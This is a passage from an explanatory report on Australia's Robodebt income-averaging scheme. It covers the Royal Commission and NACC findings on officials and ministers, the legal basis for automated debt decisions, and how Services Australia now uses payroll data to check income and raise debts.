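On 6 March DHS learned that the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal practice, had found that the proposal needed no legislation to authorise the spending. This advice concerned the government's constitutional power to pay for the programme, not whether DHS could work out a debt by averaging. The NACC suggests that DHS officers may have confused the two questions, although Ryman said he had understood the difference. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that every such proposal state whether it needs legislation to be lawful, as distinct from legislation to authorise the spending, and that departments attach any legal advice on the point.

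Wilson did not know about the March emails. She relied on the checklist and the sentence about not changing how DHS assessed income, and concluded that DHS had accepted DSS's position. On 24 March, DSS sent DHS a list of the parts of the package that might need legislation. DSS did not say that income matching might need it, and Ryman took this to mean that DSS agreed with him.

DSS gave the right advice in January but let DHS's wording through in March. Its staff repeatedly asked for a warning without insisting on one, even though the proposal was part of their own minister's budget submission.

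### The committee's decision

Payne cleared the proposal on 11 March, and Campbell received a copy that evening. The proposal then became one of 51 in the social services submission. Morrison told the NACC that committee members worked mainly from the "Green Brief", a summary with comments from the Department of Finance and the Prime Minister's department. Before a budget, they met constantly for six to eight weeks, four to six hours at a time.

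The Department of Finance opposed the welfare integrity package and the Prime Minister's department supported it, according to an email McBride sent the day before the meeting. The talking points that DHS prepared for Morrison and Payne did not mention averaging or legislation.

Both ministers attended on 25 March. The head of DSS, Finn Pratt, was probably there for part of the meeting, but it is unclear from the evidence whether Campbell was. The committee had the power to approve the measure and did so. Its members had a target for the number of people DHS would check and a forecast of the savings, but the documents did not include the method DHS would use to calculate the debts. Most members had no particular reason to ask about it, but Morrison had more reason because less than five weeks earlier he had signed a minute recording DSS's legal advice.

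### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission concluded that the proposal was apt to mislead Cabinet. It did not disclose that the Department of Human Services intended to use averaging, or that the Department of Social Services had advised that this was unlawful. The Royal Commission put its referrals of six people in a sealed chapter, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report quotes.

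It found that Withnell knew both facts, played a central part in choosing the wording, and did nothing to make sure Cabinet was properly informed. It regarded this as conduct designed to mislead the committee. It also found that Campbell had been knowingly involved in misleading the same ministers, and made two further findings against her about events in 2017.

The findings on Morrison were more qualified. The Commission read the February minute as describing a scheme based on averaging, and found that Morrison had understood this. He had also been warned that the law did not allow it, and did nothing to ensure that the two departments developed the legislative changes he had agreed to. The Commission wrote that the evidence "raises for consideration" whether he had known the Cabinet proposal was misleading, or had dishonestly avoided an obvious question, but it did not conclude that he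 knew.

The Commission also rejected as untrue Morrison's testimony that officials had told him averaging was an established practice at DHS. Bill Shorten reads out this conclusion in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

### The NACC's task and methods

In April 2024 a deputy commissioner of the NACC decided not to investigate the six referrals, which drew complaints. The Inspector who oversees the agency then found that its Commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the matter and decided in February 2025 that the NACC should investigate. A different deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, conducted the investigation without the Commissioner's involvement.

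Her task was much narrower than the Royal Commission's. She had to decide only whether any of the six had engaged in corrupt conduct in specific events of 2015, 2017 and 2018. The relevant parts of the definition cover breaches of public trust and conduct that could harm the honest or impartial performance of an official's duties. Mere carelessness by a minister, or poor advice given in good faith by an official, would not normally meet it.

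Kilgour made her findings on the balance of probabilities. Under High Court case law, she also had to be more cautious about accepting evidence for a grave allegation than for a minor one. This is still a lower standard than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Kilgour had the Royal Commission's documents and transcripts, and took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. Thirty-nine of them, including all six people referred, appeared at private hearings over 35 days between August and October 2025. When she demanded more documents from the two departments, most of what they sent duplicated what she already had.

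The new evidence was therefore mainly people's memories of events ten years earlier. Kilgour noted that Withnell and many other witnesses seemed to draw on what they had since learned from the Royal Commission.

### Withnell: whom did he mean to deceive?

Kilgour found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Kimber and McBride, and through them DSS. The finding did not depend on whether every DSS officer had believed him, because he had acted dishonestly in doing his job.

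Withnell told the Royal Commission that DHS had abandoned averaging before Cabinet considered the proposal, but he told the NACC that averaging would have remained, only as a last resort after an officer had investigated by hand. His lawyers then submitted that there was too little evidence to establish what he had said at the meeting.

Kilgour rejected all of this, partly because the numbers didn't fit. DHS could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, but under the proposal it would investigate about 867,000 over three years. DHS had also calculated its costs and savings on the assumption that it would average people's income automatically when they did not reply. If it had really given up averaging, the ministers would have approved a plan with no working method and no valid costings. Withnell agreed under questioning that this would have been a gross deception of Cabinet.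 Kilgour thought the story so implausible that she called it a deliberate lie.

She also relied on a draft brief of July 2015 that Withnell had edited extensively. It reported that 60 per cent of people in the pilot had not responded, and that DHS had raised debts against them from the tax data. Withnell suggested that he must have missed that part.

Kilgour disagreed with the Royal Commission about whether Withnell had also meant to deceive the ministers. Britton and Ryman believed that averaging the income of people who ignored a letter was no different in principle from the old practice of averaging as a last resort, and so needed no legislation. Kilgour thought it reasonably possible that Withnell had come to share their view by 26 February, in which case he would not have intended to mislead the committee about the law.

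He testified, however, that he had always believed automatic averaging was unlawful, and he claimed to have told Golightly so. Kilgour found no trace of this in his many emails to her, and neither Britton nor Ryman recalled hearing it from him.

The two inquiries disagree about what Withnell believed. Kilgour's answer is generous to him. The sentence Withnell used to reassure DSS was also in the proposal that went to ministers, and it concealed averaging from them whatever he thought about the law. But the allegation was that he set out to deceive Cabinet, and the evidence of his intention is much better for the meeting with DSS than for the proposal, because he admitted what he had said at the meeting.

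Kilgour concluded that Withnell acted as he did because he was exhausted and had given up resisting Golightly. Witnesses described Golightly as a bully and said her subordinates were afraid to bring her bad news. Kilgour thought Golightly had probably passed on DSS's "bottom line" to Withnell and told him to do something about it. Kilgour also considered whether Golightly had ordered the deception itself, but dismissed this as speculation. Golightly was not among the NACC's witnesses. Withnell's lawyers argued that he had acted on Golightly's instructions, but Kilgour said this would not have excused him.

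### Campbell and Morrison

The NACC found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct, which contradicts the Royal Commission's finding that she was knowingly involved in misleading ministers. The documents can support suspicion that she was knowingly involved, but they do not prove it. On 22 January she received two drafts, only one of which described averaging. In February she received the minute containing DSS's legal advice, and in March she received a Cabinet proposal that did not include that advice.

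An attentive reader would have noticed the difference, and Campbell called herself "detail obsessed". But there is no record that anyone told her what Withnell had said to DSS. She told the NACC that she did not remember Golightly telling her that DSS had dropped its demand for legislation. Golightly also decided not to send Campbell the July 2015 brief on the pilot, which described how DHS was raising debts.

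Kilgour did not accept that Morrison should have realised the proposal was misleading. She wrote that ministers had to rely on their departments and on the summary before them. In her view, he missed the problem because DHS, and DSS in particular, had failed to tell him that the proposal needed legislation. She found no breach of any personal duty of honesty or good faith.

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as a rejection of the case against him. He repeated his sympathy for those affected and blamed officials for giving ministers wrong advice. He is right that he did not originate the proposal and that Kilgour's conclusion clears him of dishonestly misleading Cabinet.

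Some of Morrison's claims need qualifying. He writes that history would have been different had DSS not "withheld" its advice about legislation. This is broadly true of March 2015, but the minute he signed in February contained the advice. He also writes that implementation began after he had left the portfolio. This is true of the online system, but staff began running the manual version in July 2015, and he remained the minister until September. The pilot he describes as a safeguard used averaging from the start.

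Morrison also takes the NACC's report to show that his evidence about averaging was not untrue. Kilgour found that DHS had long used averaging as a last resort, and that the new evidence changed how the matter should be understood. But the Royal Commission had also accepted that the old practice existed. It rejected Morrison's claim that someone had told him the averaging proposed in the minute was an established practice. The older practice makes his account more believable, but it cannot show what officials told him.

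The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a far-left outlet, accused the NACC of presenting the opposite of the truth and called Morrison the scheme's "political architect and driver". The 2014 emails do not support that description, because DHS had designed the scheme and counted the files before he became the responsible minister. The article is more persuasive when it quotes an earlier finding that Morrison had failed in his ministerial responsibility to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the proposal was lawful.

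That finding is compatible with Kilgour's. She was deciding whether Morrison had been dishonest, and a minister can act honestly and still fail to ask a question his office requires him to ask. In February he had agreed that the departments should work on legislative changes, but in March he took Cabinet a proposal that supposedly needed none. He may have assumed that officials had solved the problem, as ministers with dozens of proposals often must. But the documents did not explain how, and asking would have been a modest precaution.

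### Why nobody was referred for prosecution

In its summary of the case, the National Anti-Corruption Commission said it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Withnell had committed an offence. It reached the same conclusion about Wilson, who it found had engaged in serious corrupt conduct over separate events in 2017. The possible offences included dishonestly influencing a public official, which carried up to five years in prison, and giving false or misleading information to the government.

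The main obstacle was that prosecutors could not use key admissions from the investigation. People summoned to a NACC hearing must answer questions even if the answers incriminate them, so the law generally prevents prosecutors from using those answers against them. Without Withnell's admissions, a case about the 27 February meeting would have rested largely on McBride's memory and the altered drafts. Britton, who was in the room, did not remember the crucial statement.

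The NACC made no recommendations of its own. It considered that the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and that these should be enough to prevent similar conduct. It had nothing to refer in the cases of Morrison, Campbell and the two others it cleared of corrupt conduct.

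## Who decided each debt, and why the scheme was not stopped sooner

By law, the head of a department was responsible for deciding whether each person owed money, and under the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) a computer made that decision in the head's name. The ministers who approved the scheme in March 2015 did not decide individual debts. Staff, tribunal members, lawyers and watchdogs all had chances to challenge the debts, and some did, but DHS kept averaging incomes until November 2019.

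### The power to let a computer decide

Social security law gives most decisions to "the Secretary", the head of the department responsible for that law. No one person could decide so many cases, so the Secretary can delegate the power to officers. Since 2001 the Secretary has also been able to have a computer make decisions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024).

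Section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1999), as it stood in 2014, just before the scheme began, let the Secretary arrange to use computer programs "under the Secretary's control" for any purpose for which the Secretary could make decisions. The program's decision then counted in law as the Secretary's own.

Without that last rule, it might be unclear whether a computer had made a legal decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) discusses Pintarich, a taxpayer who had received a tax bill of $1.16 million. A computer-generated letter later appeared to let him settle for a lump sum that included the interest. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision to waive any interest, because no officer had considered the question. Section 6A rules out that argument for benefit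 debts, so a person who received a debt from OCI could challenge it like any other decision of the Secretary.

But section 6A did not widen the Secretary's powers over debts. DHS could use a program only for decisions that the Secretary could already make, and the Secretary could not lawfully raise a debt on an average alone, so section 6A did not make the averaged debts lawful. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the requirements of administrative law are the same whether a human or a system decides. Officers who averaged incomes by hand were also acting unlawfully.

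Section 6A also has no safeguards, such as a requirement that a person check the program's results or that the department tell people a computer decided their case. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Commission criticised the way Parliament had added such powers to one law after another without setting standards for which decisions departments should automate, or for how people could understand and appeal them. Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* still directs the agency's staff to section 6A.

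### Asking for reasons when nobody had considered the case

Under OCI, the Secretary was legally responsible for each debt but had never seen the file, and often nobody else had either. The debt had a legal basis only if the department believed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight, and nobody had formed that belief. Staff who understood the calculation could repeat it but could not explain why the department would believe this.

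People had to ask for a review to have a person consider their case, often without knowing how DHS had calculated the figure they were disputing. The Royal Commission found that the process bewildered recipients and was at times impenetrable. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission as calling the system "extremely rigid", because coded rules stay in place until someone changes them. A human officer who saw the same mistake several times in a week might have begun to doubt the method.

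In February 2017 DHS added a manual step before any calculation that used averaging. It also suspended averaging until August for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished the review. After that, officers made these decisions under delegated powers, as one did in Deanna Amato's case. From 2017–18 to 2019–20, DHS still used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of debts. An officer could now be asked for reasons, but officers were instructed to use averaging when people did not respond.

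### Staff who raised concerns

The Royal Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. Some staff had seen the problems a year earlier. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the new process did not gather the information she needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, then with her director and assistant director.

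On 25 January 2017 the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, emailed all staff about what she called misrepresentations in the media. She assured them that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated and recovered debts. Taylor, who had seen the change happen, wrote to Campbell the same day. The Commission found that this assurance was false, and that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns of Taylor or another whistleblower.

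Taylor had no power to stop the scheme and could only tell people who did. Her experience suggests that DHS had enough information about its own process. The public service union also wrote to ministers and executives from early 2017 but received little meaningful response. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that Services Australia consult frontline staff when it designs new programs and set up proper ways for managers to respond to them.

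On 31 January 2017 Campbell sought outside help from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, which worked with DHS until June and nearly finished a report on the scheme's deficiencies. DHS never received the report. The Commission inferred that Campbell had stopped it because it would damage the department's reputation and her own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) also examined this episode and found no corrupt conduct by Campbell.

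### Tribunal rulings that changed only one debt at a time

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could set aside a debt and direct DHS how to recalculate it. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, then a tribunal member, set aside a debt, ruling that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He directed DHS to use its legal powers to obtain the person's fortnightly salary records. A DHS lawyer reviewed the ruling and found no error of law and no grounds for an appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed DHS's appeals branch, accepted in evidence that declining to appeal meant admitting that Carney was right.

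DHS felt free to disregard such rulings in other cases because other tribunal members had accepted averaging. This argument has some merit, since a first-level tribunal ruling did not bind the department in other cases and officials often have to work with conflicting decisions. But the normal way to settle the conflict was to appeal, and DHS avoided doing so. The Act also required the Secretary to apply government policy "with due regard to" relevant tribunal decisions.

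The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so recipients and their lawyers could not find them. DHS also did not tell other tribunal members about the rulings or that it had chosen not to appeal. The Royal Commission found that this breached the government's duty to act as a model litigant, which includes helping a tribunal reach the right decision. The Commonwealth disputed this.

After another adverse ruling on 4 May 2018, an internal advice noted that an appeal would make the question of illegality public and undermine the "whole approach" of OCI. DSS discontinued the appeal.

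By then the argument was already public. On 20 July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks had presented a paper on the scheme's legal problems at an administrative law conference. While he was still speaking, a DHS lawyer in the audience emailed summaries to the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino. Musolino forwarded a summary to Campbell at 8.41 that evening. Neither Musolino nor Campbell sought outside advice.

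In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) describes an almost total breakdown of institutional checks. He says Australia relies more on tribunal review of individual decisions than on court challenges or public hearings before a policy begins. Tribunal review suited occasional mistakes, but under Robodebt DHS raised debts against hundreds of people a day on average, and most never appealed. The tribunal could correct the cases that reached it, but its decisions did not affect the rest.

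### How officials misled the Ombudsman in 2017

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could look at the scheme as a whole. The office can compel officials to answer questions and produce documents, and its public reports are influential, but it cannot overturn a debt. When it opened its investigation in January 2017, it told DSS that it would examine whether the scheme complied with the law.

DSS's lawyers had advised against averaging incomes in December 2014. On 16 January, three DSS officials, Serena Wilson, Catherine Halbert and Emma Kate McGuirk, met the Ombudsman's staff. According to the Royal Commission, all three knew of the lawyers' advice and knew that DHS was averaging incomes, but they did not mention the advice.

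Two days later McGuirk asked for new advice from Anne Pulford, a DSS lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice. Pulford now wrote that DHS could use averaging as a last resort. The Commission concluded that she probably knew this was wrong and had written it under pressure from McGuirk, because DSS needed to justify continuing the scheme.

On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for the legal basis of averaging. A draft reply included both advices, but the version DSS sent included only the one from 2017. The Commission found that Wilson had decided to leave out the earlier advice.

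This might have worked, but DHS had separately given the Ombudsman the minute that Scott Morrison signed in February 2015, which recorded DSS's view that the measure needed legislation. On 24 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS to explain. DSS replied on 1 March with a document that combined both advices with a false explanation of why they differed. It claimed that DHS had taken DSS's concerns into account in 2015 and "made adjustments to the process". DSS did not include its 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that the lawyers had been advising on the same method.

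Finn Pratt, the head of DSS, then signed a letter stating that the department was satisfied the scheme was operating in line with legislative requirements. He had not known about the 2014 advice, and did not ask whether there was any. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the letter and published it with his report in April. For the next two years both departments cited the report as evidence that the scheme was lawful, although the Ombudsman had not examined that question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission still writes in its summary that he had "determined" that OCI complied with the law.

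DHS was no more open with the Ombudsman. Musolino knew that he had asked for legal advice on averaging and that her own lawyers had written two relevant documents that January, but she did not make sure his office received them. DHS officials also treated the contents of his report as negotiable, and nobody in his office corrected them.

The deception does not fully excuse the Ombudsman. His staff had the 2015 minute and could see that DSS's explanations were incomplete. They could have used their powers to demand the missing documents, obtained their own legal advice, or had the question referred to the tribunal. The office had drafted a passage on legality but left it out.

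Nine years later the NACC found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, but it found no corrupt conduct by Halbert. The Royal Commission had found that each woman knowingly engaged in conduct "intended to mislead, and/or had the effect of misleading" the Ombudsman. That wording did not settle whether Halbert meant to deceive anyone. The NACC's decision clears her of corruption but does not show that the information DSS supplied was accurate.

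### Legal advice that stayed in draft

Before January 2017, DHS had no advice on whether it could legally average incomes as the scheme did. Barry Jackson, then acting head of the department, asked for legal advice on 6 January after officials repeatedly assured him that averaging was a long-standing practice. According to the Royal Commission, Campbell told officers to stop working on the request because she feared the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful.

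On 21 January Malisa Golightly, the DHS deputy secretary who had overseen the proposal in 2015, wrote to Musolino about the media coverage and used the phrase "not scare the horses". The Commission took the email to mean that Golightly wanted DHS's own lawyers to confirm that averaging was lawful, and did not want outside advice. Those lawyers could find only weak arguments that it was lawful. Musolino never told the department's executives this in writing, and never recommended independent advice.

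| Date | Advice on averaging | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | DSS lawyers doubted that it was lawful | DSS told DHS the conclusion but did not hand over the advice |
| January 2017 | DHS lawyers found only weak arguments for it | Musolino did not warn executives in writing |
| January 2017 | A DSS lawyer accepted it as a last resort | DSS used it to reassure the Ombudsman |
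| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised against it | DSS paid for the draft but never had it finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers thought Madeleine Masterton's court challenge had good prospects | DHS took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that it could not establish a debt | DSS received the advice six weeks later |

The 2018 legal advice came closest to ending the scheme early. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at DSS, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017, and Carney's article strengthened her doubts. DSS first refused her request for outside advice, but another manager, Allyson Essex, agreed to it in July 2018. Clayton Utz sent its draft advice on 14 August.

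Lumley kept asking what would happen next. She prompted a colleague to raise the advice with Essex in September, compiled a folder of all the legal advice on the scheme, and wrote again in December. Essex had agreed that the minister should receive a brief, but nobody sent one. Two senior colleagues said that Essex never told them about the advice, and the Commission believed them. It suggested that Essex had hesitated because the advice would be awkward for Campbell, who had become head of DSS in September 2017.

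Officials could treat draft advice as unfinished, and the DSS lawyers let Essex's branch decide what to do with it. The Royal Commission recommended that both departments either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not.

Musolino's advice also influenced her new department head, Renée Leon. In February 2018, Leon read about one of Carney's rulings and asked, "Did we make an error?" Musolino answered that DHS had not. Leon said she asked again in about April whether the scheme was lawful, and that Musolino assured her it was, because decision-makers could rely on the best available evidence. The Commission found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for this confidence. It thought that if she had given candid advice, she would have faced the question of why she had not given it in 2017.

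The NACC investigated this advice and found no corrupt conduct by Musolino, but a lawyer can give bad advice, or fail to give necessary advice, without acting corruptly. Leon was entitled to better advice, and the Commission accepted that it was reasonable for her to rely on her chief counsel at this early stage.

### Two regulators with little appetite for a dispute

The Office of Legal Services Coordination, part of the Attorney-General's Department, oversees the rules for government lawyers. Agencies must report significant legal issues to it. In the first week of January 2017 its staff asked DHS whether the scheme was such an issue. The office's head, Sara Samios, recalled a conversation in which Musolino indicated that it was not, and the office did not pursue the matter.

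Samios made no record of the conversation and did not ask Musolino to confirm her view in writing. Her office also did not put the question to DSS, whose staff would have found it harder to deny there was a legal problem. The office had no power to force an answer, and the Royal Commission acknowledged that persistence might not have changed the answer. Even so, the Commission thought the scheme might have ended earlier if the departments had reported the issue then.

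The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, had more power but used little of it. The government had given it $4.7 million over four years to oversee the privacy risks of a related data-matching program. It carried out six assessments, three of them relevant to Robodebt, but it could not compel DHS to produce documents for an assessment. A formal investigation would have given it that power, but it did not open one.

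The information commissioner's office had grounds for a privacy investigation. DHS had kept matched tax data that its own 2004 protocol required it to destroy, and had used some of it for the first 860,000 or so discrepancies. The Royal Commission also saw a serious question about whether the tax office had disclosed the data lawfully, because the tax office did not necessarily know how DHS would use it. A privacy investigation might have interrupted the scheme before anyone resolved the dispute over averaging. The Royal Commission called the information commissioner's office "too muted" in its approach. The former and current commissioners declined to give evidence, and the Royal Commission made no findings against them personally.

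### The ministers from 2016 to 2019

Alan Tudge became Minister for Human Services in February 2016 and promoted the scheme as a crackdown on welfare fraud and non-compliance. The Royal Commission found that he knew fraud was a very small part of the problem but did not correct the impression that it was a large part. When criticism grew in January 2017, he asked DHS for a lot of information, some of which turned out to be wrong, and ordered improvements to the system, including the manual step before averaging.

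The Commission accepted that Tudge wanted the system to work better, but thought he was largely trying to save face. He did not try to review averaging itself or the burden on recipients to disprove a debt, even after the Australian Council of Social Service raised both with him. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor.

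The Commission's harshest finding about Tudge was that he abused his power as a minister by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. Tudge believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to continue the scheme, but the Commission pointed out that he could still have looked into the scheme's problems and taken them to a more senior minister.

Christian Porter was Minister for Social Services and stood in for Tudge over the summer of 2016–17. He knew that DHS was averaging incomes. He assumed the scheme was lawful because Cabinet proposals normally go through legal checks, but he had never read the proposal for this scheme. The Commission found that he should have told DSS to show him its legal advice. If he had, he would presumably have seen the 2014 advice. Porter said in evidence that officials should have raised Hanks's July 2017 criticisms with him, or at least with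 the head of Tudge's department. He was right, although the scheme's accuracy had been front-page news for months by then.

Michael Keenan replaced Tudge in December 2017. DHS told him that the scheme's legal basis was "sound" and that the Ombudsman had endorsed its accuracy. In June 2018 he approved a plan to stop some people with Robodebt debts from leaving the country, commenting, "We can go harder with this measure." The Commission found that DHS had briefed him badly, but that he had failed in his responsibility to satisfy himself that the department was acting lawfully.

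Stuart Robert took over in 2019. The Commission found that DHS told him on 4 July that government lawyers expected to lose on averaging, though it never gave him the advice in writing. He still defended the accuracy of the debts in interviews, using statistics that the Commission found he knew could not be right. Robert said Cabinet solidarity required ministers to support government programs in public, but the Commission said solidarity did not require them to make false statements of fact.

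The Goulburn Post reported that, after the report came out, Robert welcomed its recommendations and described himself as the minister who had "worked hard to get the legal advice and close down" the scheme. He ordered the end of averaging in November 2019, within two weeks of learning of the Solicitor-General's advice, but the Commission found that he had known for four months that the scheme was in legal trouble.

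In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government placed ultimate responsibility on ministers of the former government. Those ministers' political opponents wrote the response, but their account of how ministerial responsibility should work is fair. Holmes wrote in her preface, which Tasmanian Times reprints, that anti-welfare rhetoric was not confined to one side of politics.

### From Masterton's challenge to the end of averaging

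Madeleine Masterton's court challenge, filed on 4 February 2019, forced DHS to obtain proper legal advice. On 22 February the Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, sent Leon a draft of his follow-up report, which included a section on whether averaging was lawful.

On 7 March Leon apparently agreed to ask lawyers at the Australian Government Solicitor about DHS's chances in court. The next day she wrote to Manthorpe that the legal position was "not uncertain", and objected that his comments could influence the court. Manthorpe removed the section. On 27 March the government lawyers advised that Masterton had good prospects of winning. Two days later Manthorpe sent Leon an advance copy of the final report, and she did not correct what she had told him.

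The Commission found Leon's assurance misleading and thought its purpose was to avoid scrutiny. She had not designed the scheme and had previously received bad advice about it, but by March 2019 she knew that DHS needed advice on the question she was describing as settled.

The government lawyers had recommended asking senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, and DHS took five months to prepare the brief. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September and concluded that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. On 11 October another barrister advised that the Commonwealth had no "properly arguable defence" to Amato's claim. Leon did not tell Robert about the Solicitor-General's opinion until 29 October, and DSS, which was responsible for the legislation, received it on 7 November. The Commission saw no bad faith in Leon's delay and suggested that she may have hesitated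 partly because both departments had long discouraged bad news.

According to Leon, Robert's first response was that "legal advice is just advice". Robert did not recall the conversation, and the Commission thought his memory was mistaken but attached no significance to the remark. Leon and Robert also gave different accounts of a meeting on 8 November. Robert's diary records that he instructed Leon to stop using tax data as the sole or partial basis for debts. Leon said she proposed apologising and admitting the error, and he answered, "We absolutely will not be doing that, we will double down."

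Both accounts may be largely true. The Commission concluded that Robert probably said "double down", but meant that the government would look for other ways to recover debts and would not apologise. Four days later, before ministers on the Expenditure Review Committee met, Robert asked Christian Porter, by then Attorney-General, whether he agreed with the Solicitor-General. Porter said he did.

On 19 November Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. Lawyers filed the class action the same day, and the government conceded Amato's case the following week. It did not promise refunds until 29 May 2020, eight months after the Solicitor-General's advice, and closed the scheme on 30 June. DSS's lawyers had first doubted that the scheme was lawful about five and a half years earlier.

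### Public service sanctions

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, announced the results of disciplinary inquiries into 16 current and former officials. Twelve had breached the public service's code of conduct, a total of 97 times. He named only the two former department heads, Campbell (12 breaches) and Leon (13 breaches).

These counts are a poor measure of who was more to blame. Campbell headed DHS when it created the scheme and throughout its most heavily automated period. Leon inherited the scheme and was in charge when DHS finally sought the advice that ended it, but she delayed passing that advice on and misled the Ombudsman.

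Penalties for officials who still worked in the public service included reprimands, fines and demotions. Campbell and Leon had left, and the law allowed such penalties only for current employees. The Royal Commission had recommended formally declaring the penalty that a former official would have received, as was already possible in Queensland. The declaration would not affect their past pay or position, but a department could consider it if they applied to return or sought consulting work.

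## How Services Australia checks income and raises debts now

Services Australia now checks most earnings in the fortnight it pays a benefit, instead of years later. Employers report each pay to the tax office, and the agency enters those amounts in the fortnightly reports that people on income support submit. Recipients confirm or correct the amounts, and a computer then works out their benefit.

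When the government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, Services Australia still had a fortnightly income test and tax data that mostly came as yearly totals. Two later changes dealt with this mismatch. From December 2020, the agency counted income when the employer paid it rather than when the person earned it, and it began to receive payroll figures for each pay.

### Counting income when the employer pays it

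The old rule was awkward for people whose pay periods started and ended on different days from Centrelink's fortnights. A casual worker might have to split a payslip between two reports, using old rosters and hourly rates.

Services Australia now bases income support on the gross employment income paid to a person, and to any partner, during each fortnight, according to staff instructions released under freedom of information (Services Australia, 2026). Someone paid $850 on a Thursday reports $850 for the fortnight containing that Thursday, whichever days they worked.

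The new rule also suits the purpose of the fortnightly test, which is to support people when they have little money. A person who starts a job usually has no extra money to spend until the first pay arrives. The drawback is that a final pay can reduce the benefit after a job has ended.

Services Australia bases fortnightly family payments on an estimate of the family's yearly income, then compares the estimate with the family's actual income after the year ends. A yearly total is the correct measure for these payments, but the comparison still produces a large share of all debts.

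### Payroll figures in the fortnightly report

In 2020, a few months after the government promised the Robodebt refunds, iTnews' *Services Australia prepares to match payroll data to prevent overpayments* reported the agency's plan to use Single Touch Payroll, through which employers send payroll information to the tax office each time they pay staff. By the end of August 2023, most employers were using its second version, which separates pay into wages, allowances, leave and other components.

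Employers report running totals for the financial year, so Services Australia has to work out each pay by subtraction:

pay for this period = year-to-date total now − year-to-date total at the previous pay

If the total was $8,400 after the last pay and is $9,250 now, the person has received $850. According to *Single Touch Payroll (STP)*, a Services Australia guide for staff, the software then shows the person the employer's name, business number and any other trading names, and asks whether they work there. It fills in the pay, and the person compares it with their payslip, changes it if necessary and confirms it. Services Australia cannot apply the figure to their record until they confirm it.

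This removes several causes of the false debts raised under Robodebt. The agency has a payment date for each amount, so it does not need to spread a total over employment dates that may be wrong. Showing trading names helps people recognise their employers, which makes them less likely to declare the same job twice. People also check a recent payslip instead of trying to remember a job from five years ago. If they do not respond, the software does not treat the lack of response as agreement.

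Compliance officers step in when a person reporting online or through the automated phone line does one of the following:

- rejects the same employer twice
- changes the first pay shown for an employer
- lowers the figure by more than $299 in two fortnights in a row, or in two separate fortnights within six months
- receives the Disability Support Pension or Carer Payment and confirms that they work full-time, or denies it in two fortnights in a row.

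Services Australia describes these contacts as early education to prevent both underpayments and overpayments. But apart from the check on a first pay, the triggers for changed amounts apply only to reductions. A person who accepts a figure that is too high, and is underpaid as a result, does not trigger any of them.

### Errors that payroll data can still produce

Employers can correct their payroll reports at any time, and a correction can make the subtraction give the wrong result. Suppose an employer reports a pay of $1,000 when it paid $800, and the person notices and enters $800. The employer then corrects its records and pays another $800, which brings the total for the year to $1,600. If the software subtracts the original $1,000, it will show the second pay as $600. Someone who trusts that figure will under-report by $200 and may be overpaid.

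Services Australia warns staff about this effect and expects people to correct the amount using their payslips. But if an employer changes its data after a person has submitted a report, staff can see the change and the person cannot.

A person may have to report their income before their employer has run the payroll, for example before a public holiday or a trip overseas. They must then enter the amount they expect to receive. According to Services Australia's *Single Touch Payroll (STP) processing*, payroll data that arrive after the reporting period do not appear in a later report for the person to check. If the estimate was wrong, the person has to notice the error and contact the agency.

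The payroll feed also does not include the partner's pay, the hours a person worked, or whether an allowance only repaid them for work expenses, all of which affect a benefit. People who report through the automated phone line have fewer ways to adjust the figures and may need to speak to an officer. Once someone has confirmed a pay, they cannot correct it themselves and must give an officer evidence.

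These errors are usually smaller than those under Robodebt and easier to fix, because each involves a single recent pay. But recipients are still responsible for finding them, and those who have the most trouble with payslips and online forms are the least likely to notice a mistake.

### From a possible overpayment to a debt

When new information suggests that someone was overpaid, the computer recalculates their entitlement and registers an "undetermined debt", which is only a possible debt at this stage. For cases that staff handle, Services Australia's *Actioning an undetermined debt on the Debt Management and Information System* lists three outcomes: an officer can raise the debt for recovery, waive it, or close the case because the person owes nothing.

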